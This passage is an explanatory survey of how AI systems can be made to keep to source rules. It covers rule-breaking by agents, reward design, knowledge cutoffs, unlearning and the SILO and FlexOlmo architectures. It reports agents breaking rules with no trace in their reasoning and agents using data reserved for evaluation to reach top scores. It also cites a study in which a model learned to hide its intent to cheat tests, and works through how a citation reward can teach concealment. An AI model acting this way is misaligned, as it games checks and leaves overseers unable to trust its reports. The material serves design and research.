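Disregard is the hardest failure to establish, because the developer first has to rule out the other four. The model's stated reasoning can help. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined agents that recommended vendors that lacked a required certification. The agents' reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of 6,743 violations, so in those cases they had neither missed nor forgotten it. A simulated employee had pressured some of these agents, so not all of them broke the rule purely on their own initiative.

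In the other 4%, the agent justified its choice only by cost, quality or delivery, so a person reviewing its reasoning would see no sign of a violation. Mistral Small had the highest rate of these silent violations, at 7.4%, although it ranked second for following the rule overall. A developer who picks a model for its high compliance rate may therefore get one whose remaining violations are harder to notice.

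Breaking a source rule can also improve the result. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) analysed 312 runs in which coding agents built prediction models under rules about which data they could use. In five runs, the agent trained its model on a labelled file that the rules reserved for evaluation. In five others, the agent drew information from the batch of cases it was supposed to score one by one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores, so anyone who kept the best-scoring run would have kept one that broke the rules. Without the ten runs, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. The scores don't show whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

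Some violations may come from habit and not from any attempt to do better. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions not to use a particular word. If *P*₀ is the probability that the model would have used the word without the instruction, the fitted chance of a violation was

*p*(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀)).

This gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and about 45% for one it would almost certainly have used. The experiment tested only single words, so it only suggests what might happen with sources. But the instruction "don't use Wikipedia" may be least reliable on the questions where a model would be most likely to use Wikipedia. Naming the permitted sites instead might help and would be easy to test. If habit is the cause, the violations should continue even when Wikipedia adds nothing to the answer.

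### A benchmark of consulting tasks

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested agents on 70 management consulting tasks, each with two to four files from a client. Thirteen of the tasks were designed to test whether an agent keeps to authorised sources when others are easier to use. In one, an Indian maker of car parts wants to know whether to enter the European market. The agent may use the client's files and market reports from the research firm Mordor Intelligence, but no other outside data.

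The agents were OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. On the 13 tasks, o3 averaged 55.5 out of 100, Gemini 47.3 and Claude 38.1. It would be easy to read these as compliance rates, but they measure the overall quality of the answers. Each score combines *V*, the percentage of task-specific checks that the answer passed, with *r*, an expert's average mark from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

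score = 0.5 × *V* + 0.5 × (*r* / 3) × 100.

If the expert gives a 0 on any criterion, the whole score becomes 0. An agent that used only authorised sources could therefore still score 0 because it produced an unusable slide. The marking guide allows 2 out of 3 for data integrity when 10–20% of the sourcing has gaps. An answer that received that mark, got full marks on the other criteria and passed 90% of its checks would score about 92.

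The scores measure more than whether an agent obeys the source rule, as the car-parts task shows. The task's main trap is a spreadsheet note that limits the client to exporting, without building a factory in Europe. An agent that missed the note could obey the source rule and still recommend the wrong decision. The experts' solution also uses a dollar-to-rupee exchange rate for 22 April 2026. Unless the client's files supplied that rate, the solution needed information that a strict reading of the rule would forbid.

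Thirteen tasks are too few to rank the agents on how well they follow source rules, and Asthana and colleagues found that the differences between agents on these tasks were small relative to the spread of the scores. The models are also no longer current. The 13 tasks don't cover all the benchmark's source rules, since some of the other 57 tasks also restricted sources, including one about a call centre that allowed only four internal files.

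The paper also contradicts itself about the overall ranking. Its main results put o3 first with 61.4, followed by Gemini with 52.6 and Claude with 38.5, but several passages give the reverse order. One of those passages refers to 42 attempts per agent instead of 70, so it is probably left over from an earlier version with fewer tasks. If so, the ranking may have reversed as the benchmark grew, which is another reason not to choose an agent based on the ranking.

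In one task, about reassigning delivery riders in India, the agent was supposed to use only the files provided. Claude's answer cited a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component and two questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow about reading tables in CSV format with the Python library pandas. All three pages exist, so checking for broken links would not have caught the problem.

Asthana and colleagues call these hallucinated citations and argue that Claude tends to generate content when it can't access its sources. Claude may instead have found the Stack Overflow pages while searching for help with a data file, then listed them as if they were evidence about delivery riders. A programmer might look up such pages when a CSV file won't open, and an analysis of the experts' comments suggested that Claude had failed to read the files in 27 of the 70 tasks. This explanation doesn't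 easily account for the datasheet, and only a log of the agent's searches could settle the question. If file access was the cause, a readable file might have prevented the problem, but a more strongly worded source rule would not have.

### Training models to follow source rules

Developers can also train a model to follow source rules more reliably. One method is to show it examples, as OpenAI did when it trained WebGPT on people's browsing. For source rules, the examples should include tasks in which the permitted sources don't have the answer and the correct response is to say so. Otherwise, the model may learn that every question gets a complete answer. Developers also have to check how the examples were produced, because training on only the best runs from *Identical Runs, Different Results* would have taught the model to use the forbidden data.

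Another method, proposed by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), is to teach a model which instructions take priority. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, and then by text from web pages and other tools. They used examples to train GPT-3.5 to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it was consistent with higher-ranking ones and to ignore it if it conflicted with them. Under this ranking, the model should keep to a hospital's source rule even if a user tells it not to, and should ignore any instruction on a web page to cite that page.

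In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues gave models simple conflicting instructions about things like format, one in the system message and one from the user. The models did not reliably follow the system message, and they often preferred a particular kind of constraint wherever it appeared. A developer might therefore see a model obey the system message in one test and wrongly conclude that it generally ranks system messages above user messages.

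Results from 2026 suggest that the problem remains. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, pressure from an employee sometimes led agents to break rules despite a standing instruction meant to protect against such pressure, and the agents mentioned that instruction in only 3.3% of the resulting violations. *ScrapeBench* is harder to interpret in terms of instruction priority. A website's terms are text from a tool, so they rank below the user's request, and a model that follows the ranking strictly might scrape the site because the user told it to. Priority training helps a model decide whose instruction to follow, but it can't protect a publisher's rule unless someone who ranks above the user supports that rule.

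Putting a rule in the prompt does not remove a model's tendency to finish the task. In the study of AI contribution rules, some projects required agents to disclose that AI had written the code, while others banned such code, so the agent should have refused. When the prompt quoted the disclosure rule word for word, disclosure rose to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. When it quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 refused only 10% of the time and the other three agents never refused. Models may follow source rules more readily, because leaving out a source is less drastic than abandoning a task. But if the excluded source is the only one with the answer, obeying the rule also means leaving the task unfinished.

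This tendency may come from how developers reward models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, software or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, found that every model it tested violated the constraints in more than half of the cases. Models often exceeded limits on the number of tool calls, and the paper suggests that this is because training rewards eventual success through trial and error. Developers could include compliance in the reward by having software check the sources and subtract points for any the rule excludes.

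### How a citation reward can teach concealment

The effect of such a reward depends on which record the software checks. Suppose graders give an answer 0.8 for quality if the model uses a blocked website and 0.6 if it doesn't, and the penalty for using the website is 0.5. The software could look for the website in the answer's citations or in the log of pages the model opened.

| What the model does | Reward if software checks citations | Reward if software checks the log |
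|---|---|---|
| Avoids the blocked website | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uses it and cites it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uses it without citing it | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the software checks only the citations, the model gets the highest reward by using the website and not citing it. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because the software never applies it when the citation is missing. If the software checks the log, the model gets the highest reward by avoiding the website, as long as the penalty is larger than the 0.2 gain in quality.

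A bonus for citing approved sources can have a similar effect. The model could base a paragraph on the blocked website, find a page with similar wording on an approved one, and cite that page instead. The answer would then appear to follow the rule, and users would know less about where it came from than if the developer had never trained the model on citations.

OpenAI researchers have observed this kind of learning in programming tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model that sometimes cheated to pass the tests. When they penalised it for revealing the intention to cheat in its written reasoning, it learned to leave the intention out and continued to cheat. The experiment didn't involve citations, but the incentive was the same, because the penalty applied to the visible sign of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

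Checking the log removes only part of the incentive to use the website, because a model can still benefit from snippets and second-hand content that the log doesn't record as visits. During training, developers can also block the website in the tools, so that the model can't learn to prefer using it. But a model that followed the rule only because the website was blocked may use the website once it becomes available.

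Developers can also raise the reward for avoiding the source. In the example, an honest answer gets 0.6 because graders compare it with a more complete answer that broke the rule. If they instead judged each answer by what the permitted sources could support, a response that clearly reported the gap could get 0.8 as well. Developers could also penalize the model less for admitting that it used an excluded source than for hiding a use that the log reveals. Where the log is reasonably complete, admitting the use would then have a higher expected reward than hiding it. The smaller penalty must still exceed what the model gains by using the source.

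## Excluding what the model learned in training

A model can break a source rule without opening a page, because the excluded source may have been in its training data. During training, software shows the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model predicts the text better. This mixes Wikipedia's influence with that of every other source, so nobody can simply find and delete it. A search filter only stops text from entering the context window. If a developer blocks Wikipedia, the model can't open the article on semaglutide, but it can still write what it learned from an old copy.

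The same information usually reaches a model through several sources. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training data often contain both the original news about a company and later articles about how the market reacted. Leaving out the company's announcement would not stop the model from learning what was announced or what happened next.

### Three things a source rule can demand

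The rule "Don't use Reddit" also doesn't specify what the model must not do with Reddit's content. Suppose Reddit users are the only people who report that semaglutide makes coffee taste odd, and the model was trained on their posts.

- **Don't cite Reddit.** The answer may repeat the coffee claim as long as it doesn't link to Reddit.
- **Don't state what only Reddit says.** The answer must leave out the coffee claim. It may still mention nausea, which Reddit users also report, because the FDA label lists it.
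- **Don't let Reddit affect the answer.** The posts must not even make the model more likely to mention nausea, or to put it first.

A reader can check the first demand by looking at the citations and the second by finding out whether anyone else made the claim. Checking the third requires comparing the text with what the model would have written if it had never seen Reddit, and developers rarely have a second model that differs only in that way.

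For a hospital that worries about unverified claims, the second demand is usually enough, while a forecasting test needs the third.

### When a document contradicts the model

Researchers study this conflict by asking a model a question without any documents, then asking again with a document that gives a different answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) writes the two results as *P*(*a* | *q*), the probability of answer *a* given only question *q*, and *P*(*a* | *q*, *c*), the probability once the model also has document *c*. The first has to come from a separate run, because a document in the prompt may also affect what the model says it believes.

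In these tests, models usually follow the document over what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with one contradicting document at a time. Four followed it in 97% to 100% of cases when they were unsure of the fact, and in 94% to 99% when they were confident. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed fluent, plausible false documents 96% of the time.

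Even a document unrelated to the question can stop a model from using what it learned in training. According to *Three Regimes*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding irrelevant text made six models disregard their previous answers in over 60% of cases. This effect is useful to a developer who wants the model to rely only on supplied documents, but the model may also stop using correct information that the developer wanted it to keep.

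Other work gives trained-in knowledge a larger role. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on experiments from 2024, reports that models keep their own answers on well-known facts and follow documents when they are unsure. In the newer result, confidence matters only slightly, but the set-up was simple, with one document and a prompt that doesn't first bring up the model's own answer. When Qwen3-8b sometimes named a footballer's old club despite a current Wikipedia page, it also had a second document that supported the old answer. A developer with a closed corpus should therefore remove outdated documents, since even one may lead the model to return to what it learned in training.

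The model's answer may also vary from one attempt to the next. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a document and the model from conflicts within the training data, which can make a model uncertain before it is given any document. A researcher who asks only once may mistake one of several competing answers for the one the model gives consistently.

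Even when a model follows a document, its training can affect how it reads the text. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) had six models rate the climate described in historical documents from Central Europe on a seven-point scale. The models tended to rate the climate as too warm, and the bias varied with the century. Removing clues to the period suggested that they weren't just making a sensible allowance for the era. The effect was small, with the century accounting for about 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors, and some of it may arise because older documents are harder to read. A citation check would have missed the bias, because each rating was based on the right document.

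A model that grades answers can also rely on what it learned in training instead of the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies model judges in cases where the two conflict. A developer who uses a judge to check a closed-corpus system can test for this by including a few documents with changed facts and seeing whether the judge's grades follow the documents or its training.

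### Telling a model to forget

Instructing a model to act as if its training had ended earlier takes much less computation than retraining it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* with three kinds of question. The first was about facts that had changed, such as who was the US president. The second was about what a word meant, such as "TikTok" for a model that was supposed to be in 2010. The third was about the consequences of an event after the supposed cutoff. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later.

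On average across three models without special training in reasoning, the instruction worked for about 82.5% of the changed facts and 70.0% of the word meanings, but only 19.2% of the consequences. Models trained to reason at length did much better on the consequences, as these results for one version of the prompt show.

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
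| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved results with a prompt that had models restate the cutoff and then briefly recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. On questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step instead lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because it recalled later events as it reasoned. The starting rate was also much higher than in Gao and colleagues' earlier study. Even when Asai and colleagues counted any changed answer as a success, as Gao and colleagues had, GPT-4o scored 56.7% with the same basic prompt, compared with 14.4% in the earlier study. The two sets of questions differed in breadth, so neither figure shows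 much about how often the method would work elsewhere.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The basic instruction worked 72.0% of the time and the best prompt 89.5%. But the right answer under a cutoff was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%.

A model can pass all these tests by playing a role, because they measure whether it gives the answer an ignorant model should give. A stronger test compares it with a model that really is ignorant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had outcomes that were known before any of the models' training data ended, and 276 had outcomes that came after all of it had ended. The researchers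 told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for a model to suppress.

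The older questions do not appear to have been much easier, since human forecasters had Brier scores of 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, which appears to come from the runs without the cutoff instruction. With the instruction, the models' difference averaged about 0.07, still around six times the human one.

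Comparing models with different training cutoffs is another way to check whether training data affected the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered most or all of late 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On events too recent to be in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

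The models' written reasoning usually gave no sign of the leak. An automated check found no mention of later events in about 98% of the explanations. The three reasoning models mentioned later events slightly less often than the other six but had a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards these models for both obeying the instruction and getting the right answer, so they learn to justify an answer they already know. With only three such models, this is no more than a reasonable guess.

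Single explanations can be hard to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash obviously broke the rule when it predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications it wasn't supposed to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, citing how rarely wars end that quickly. That forecast may have relied on knowledge of the outcome, but a careful forecaster in early 2023 could have written the same thing.

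These results seem to conflict with the success of reasoning models on questions like the one about the Olympics. One likely explanation is that those questions have a definite alternative answer, which a model can work out by pretending the pandemic never happened. A forecast has no such answer, so the model has to set a probability while knowing what happened.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes a check for such knowledge that can be done before running a test. The researcher gives the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and asks whether the share price went up or down, allowing "don't know" as an answer. A model that has memorised the outcome will tend to answer "up" or "down".

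### Leaving text out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a source out of a model is to remove it before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the material.

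Filtering guarantees only that the documents it catches are left out of training. It can miss copies and paraphrases, as search filters do. The developer must also decide what to exclude before training, which makes filtering impractical for a user who wants to exclude one website from one answer.

A date cutoff is a broader filter that leaves out everything published after a certain day. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024, mainly for measuring how much hindsight helps financial forecasts. On stock returns, models that had seen the period they were forecasting gained an extra 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that their date-limited model predicted stock returns about as well as leading models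 did, and concluded that hindsight gave only a modest advantage there. But they note that a separate prediction model placed on top can make up for weaker language skills, so the size of the advantage may depend on the application.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. The old books contained a good deal of modern text, including library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes, and the researchers could not be sure they had removed it all. The paper also reports that Talkie, a model whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936. This could have been a guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York by 1930, but it is more likely that later text leaked into the training data.

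Teaching a model to follow instructions can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers often use a newer model to write or grade the examples. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes training Talkie on examples from old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, then training it further with a language model as the judge. Luo and colleagues had a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. They accepted an answer as a training example only if its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1914. Modern models still helped decide what TypewriterLM learned, because Claude Opus wrote questions for 1,000 of these answers and a model helped choose which answers to keep. People checked the questions for leaks.

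Luo and colleagues tested whether the cutoff had worked by measuring the probability that several models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while those from a modern Llama model changed little. This is good evidence that a cutoff worked overall, but it can't rule out that information about a particular event leaked into the training data.

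On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the historical model TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size, and 77.4% for the modern Qwen3-4B. The cutoff date of its training text is only one reason for the lower score, since TypewriterLM also had less text to learn from and took a test written in modern English. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) express interest in this kind of comparison, and their team has released a modern model with the same design and training computation as Talkie.

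### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers usually train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers but keeps its other abilities. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it is hard to tell whether the information has been removed from the model or the model has just stopped outputting it.

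*R-TOFU* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning models, checks the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. A judge model rates how far the reasoning repeats, reconstructs or hints at the fact the model was supposed to forget. This is stricter than checking answers alone, but a model may still have knowledge that its reasoning does not reveal, as the forecasting tests showed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues exposed such knowledge more simply, by compressing the unlearned models. After unlearning with methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge. When the researchers stored each parameter in four bits, the figure rose to 83%.

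Unlearning is also a poor way to enforce source rules because it usually targets facts, while a source rule concerns where the facts came from. A model trained without Reddit would still have learned that semaglutide can cause nausea, because the FDA label lists it. Removing everything Reddit users say about the drug would therefore remove permitted knowledge too. To avoid this, someone would have to work out which of those facts also appear in other sources.

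### SILO

A source is easier to remove if its text never enters the model's shared parameters. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that learns from text with few legal restrictions and looks up legally riskier text only when it runs.

1. The researchers sorted text by licence. They trained the main version of the model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on public-domain text and on text under permissive software licences.
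2. They put riskier text, such as news articles and copyrighted books, in a separate datastore. For each word in the datastore (strictly, each token), the software stores a vector that represents the preceding text.
3. When the model writes, the software looks for stored passages that resemble the text so far and checks which word came next in each. After "patients inject semaglutide once a", the closest passages may continue with "week".
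4. The software combines the two predictions, with a fixed number *λ* between 0 and 1 setting the balance: *P*(next word) = *λP*(model) + (1 − *λ*)*P*(datastore).
5. To exclude a source, the developer deletes its entries. The next answer can't draw on them, and no retraining is necessary.

Min and colleagues measured the loss in performance using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text.

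| Type of text | SILO without datastore | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight types | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The datastore closed 91% of SILO's average gap with Pythia, but the results varied widely by type of text. SILO beat Pythia on news and emails but closed only 28% of the gap on books. Each datastore held the same kind of text as the test, and a developer may not have such text. Pythia would also have improved with its own datastore. Searching the datastore made SILO considerably slower.

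One removal test measured how well SILO predicted each *Harry Potter* novel. With the other six novels in a large datastore of books, its average perplexity was 12.9. Deleting those six raised it to 16.5, which removed most of the datastore's benefit, since SILO scored 17.4 with no datastore.

The guarantee covers only the deleted entries. SILO's training text includes comments from the Hacker News forum that may quote or summarise news articles the developer later deletes. Another version was trained on Wikipedia, which summarises the plots of the *Harry Potter* novels under a permissive licence. The sorting in the first step also relied on stated licences, so mislabelled text could end up in the parameters, where it is hard to remove.

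### FlexOlmo

SILO stores the text that was left out of training, so whoever runs it must have a copy. A hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to provide one. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each data owner train a removable part of the model without handing over any data.

1. The developers train a public model with 7 billion parameters on web text.
2. Each data owner receives the public model and adds a copy of some of its internal components, called an expert module. The owner trains this module on private data and leaves the rest of the public model unchanged. Because all the owners build on the same public model, their modules can later work together.
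3. The owner also trains a short vector that describes the kind of text the module handles.
4. The developers combine the modules. As the full model processes text, a component called a router compares each token with these vectors, picks the most relevant modules and blends their outputs. The largest version has eight modules, including the public one, and uses four at a time.
5. To exclude an owner's data, the developers leave out that owner's module and vector. They don't have to retrain the others.

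Across a range of tests, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 with all eight modules. Shi and colleagues report a 41% relative improvement, but these averages give about 24%. A smaller version with four modules, which kept the data separate, scored 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5. The conventional model used about twice as much computation. When the researchers limited it to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and so to half the data, it scored 46.3.

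When the researchers removed the news module, FlexOlmo got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. The module had added little. The public model already scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model, even though the developers had used a classifier to remove news articles from its training data. Part of that 76.0 is general writing ability. The classifier probably also missed some articles, and many ordinary web pages repeat what newspapers report. Removing the news module doesn't remove anything the public model learned.

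The guarantee also has a small gap if developers take an optional last step, which improves the router with public text that resembles each owner's private data. This step adjusts the vectors of all the modules together, so an owner who later leaves may have slightly affected the vectors that remain. Developers who need a strict guarantee can skip the step, but the average score then falls from 52.4 to 51.3.

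The modules also allow only fairly coarse removal, whereas SILO can delete a single article. If a module learned from fifty newspapers and one withdraws, the module's owner has to either retrain the module or remove it, which excludes all fifty.

Sharing a module can also reveal some of the data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from a set of mathematical texts and checked whether they reproduced what came next. A model trained only on those texts reproduced 1.6% of the documents, and FlexOlmo with the module reproduced 0.7%. The public model reproduced 0.1%, though it had not trained on any of them, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. A close match therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on the source.

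### Could a model read without background knowledge?

An obvious objection to these methods is that a model needs background knowledge to read the permitted documents. Understanding an FDA label requires knowing that hypoglycaemia means low blood sugar and that a contraindication is a reason not to take a drug. The model learned this from the same training text as everything else, and some of that text was no doubt Wikipedia.

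SILO provides some evidence for the objection. In a second version, the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, as a search tool would, instead of combining two predictions. This closed only 27% of the gap with Pythia, compared with 91% for the original method. They traced most of the remaining weakness to the model, which had learned from a narrow range of text and so made poor use of unfamiliar material. But this was a small model from 2023 that received one passage at a time, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text without testing whether it understood the text.

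*Deep Ignorance* reports a more encouraging result. Its filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. This is a weakness for preventing misuse, but a system restricted to a closed corpus must be able to use supplied information that it didn't learn in training. The objection is therefore strong against removing most of the training data, but much weaker against removing one subject or website.

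A developer can also avoid the problem by applying the rule only to factual claims. A permitted document must support each one, but the model may still use what it learned in training about language, arithmetic and general reasoning. This is a sensible reading of most closed-corpus rules, and a person can check compliance by comparing the answer with the documents.

The line between facts and reasoning is not always clear. Suppose one permitted document says that semaglutide slows the emptying of the stomach, and another says that a patient takes antibiotic tablets. A model might conclude that the patient will absorb the antibiotic more slowly. That could count as reasoning from the two documents or as outside knowledge of pharmacology. It is safest for the model to include the conclusion but label it as its own inference, so that a doctor knows it is in neither document.

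A rule about factual claims can keep a model from stating what only an excluded source says, but it does not prevent that source from affecting the answer. In a forecasting test, a model trained on data that includes semaglutide's later sales could cite a 2020 document for every sentence and still pick the documents that turned out to be right. To avoid this, the tester needs a model whose training data ended by 2020, or a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

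## Preferences among permitted sources

People who prefer certain sources often don't want to forbid the others. A doctor may want an AI system to use health agencies first but accept a good newspaper report when the agencies haven't covered the question. The instruction "prefer health agencies" allows this, while "use only health agencies" would leave the question unanswered.

A preference is harder to check than a restriction. An answer that relies on a newspaper always breaks a rule to use only agency pages. To tell whether it breaks a rule to prefer them, a checker has to know which agency pages the system could have found and how good they were.

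### What "prefer" can mean

Suppose a user asks whether people with kidney disease can take semaglutide and tells the assistant to prefer FDA sources. An FDA page covers the question in one sentence, and a newspaper article covers it in detail.

"Prefer" could mean a strict order, in which the system uses other sources only if FDA pages don't address the question. It would then rely on the FDA's one sentence and ignore the article. It could mean a weighted ranking, in which FDA pages get a bonus but a much better page can still rank higher. Or it could mean tie-breaking, in which the system chooses the FDA page only when two pages are equally good, so it would use the article.

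Some arithmetic shows how the weighted version works. Suppose the search tool scores each page's relevance from 0 to 1, giving the FDA page 0.55 and the article 0.80, and ranks pages by

score = relevance + bonus,

where only FDA pages receive the bonus.

| Bonus | FDA page | Newspaper article | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Article |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Article |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 | FDA page |

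The FDA page moves ahead once the bonus exceeds the gap of 0.25. With a bonus of 0.20, the system applies the developer's preference correctly, but the preferred source still comes second.

The same formula can produce the other two meanings. A tiny bonus only breaks ties. A bonus above 1 creates a strict order, with every FDA page ahead of every other page. That would rank even an FDA page about pet food above the article, so a strict order also needs a minimum relevance, below which pages from the preferred source are ignored.

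A bonus that suits one search tool may not suit another. If a tool's scores all fall between 0.70 and 0.85, a bonus of 0.20 ranks every preferred source above all the others. If its scores run up to 30, the same bonus does little more than break ties. Developers should check the typical gaps between scores before choosing a bonus.

### Where a preference acts

A system can apply a preference at four points, including ranking, and a preference that works at one point may have no effect at the next.

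| Where it acts | Effect of preferring the FDA | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing searches | The system runs a search limited to fda.gov | The model opens a page from another search instead |
| Ranking results | FDA pages move up the list | The model reads the FDA page but follows a newspaper that contradicts it |
| Resolving a conflict | The model gives the FDA's figure, not the newspaper's | The answer cites the newspaper |
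| Displaying sources | The FDA link comes first or carries a badge | The text still relies on the newspaper |

ChatGPT may apply its own preferences when it searches. Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, reports that it limits background searches, which it generates from the user's question, to sites it already treats as trustworthy. It does this with the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to one website. Ray thinks the purpose is to reduce spam. If a system limited all its searches this way, the preference would work like an allowlist, because pages from other sites would never be ranked.

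### ChatGPT's site list

Users of ChatGPT's deep research feature can add a list of websites before the research starts, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT searches only those sites unless the user turns on a switch labelled "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search". With the switch on, ChatGPT gives the listed sites "more weight" while it searches the rest of the web.

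Users can easily set a restriction when they meant to set a preference. Someone who adds three favourite medical sites but leaves the switch off limits the search to those sites, so the report may omit something important that appears elsewhere. Connected apps, such as Google Drive, can also be available automatically, so a user who wants only the listed sites should check those too.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it applies the extra weight. An earlier version of the page described the setting only as emphasising the chosen sites. The weight could mean more searches on those sites, a higher rank in the results, or more trust when sources disagree. The finished report includes an activity history and a list of sources used, so a user can at least check whether the chosen sites appear more often by running the same question several times with the switch on and several times with no list.

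### Google's Preferred Sources

Google's similarly named feature, Preferred Sources, seems to do much less in AI answers. It launched in the United States and India in August 2025. Osborn (2025), in *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*, presented it as a way to see more from favourite sites in Top Stories, the block of news articles in Google's search results. In May 2026 Google extended it to AI Overviews, the summaries in search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. PPC Land's *Google brings Preferred Sources into AI Overviews and AI Mode today* (2026) reports that any website with fresh content became eligible, not just news sites.

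According to Google's documentation for site owners, a chosen site's content is "more likely to appear" in Top Stories, while in AI Mode and AI Overviews it "can be highlighted" with a "preferred" badge. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, which announced the extension, also promises only that users will easily spot links from sources they have chosen.

Google says the setting changes which articles appear in Top Stories, but for AI answers it mentions only a label on links. Its statements neither claim nor rule out an effect on ranking in those answers. A week before the launch, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Preferred Sources Label In AI Mode Citations* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether AI Mode had shown a link because the user preferred the site or would have shown it anyway. Android Authority's *Google is making it easier to find the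 sites* describes the result as a badge in the list of source links, which helps users sift through them. Practical Ecommerce's *FAQs for Google's Preferred Sources* also describes a label and lists open questions, such as whether preferred sites will appear for topics only vaguely related to the query.

A researcher could settle most of this by asking AI Mode the same few hundred questions from two similar accounts, one with a particular site selected, and counting how often that site appears in the links each account gets. Switching the selection to the other account halfway through would help separate its effect from other personalisation. Even if the site appeared more often when selected, the text of the answers might be the same.

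For a user who wants FDA material to influence an answer, the main difference between the products is that ChatGPT's setting is supposed to affect the research, while Google's badge helps the user notice an FDA link after Google has chosen the sources.

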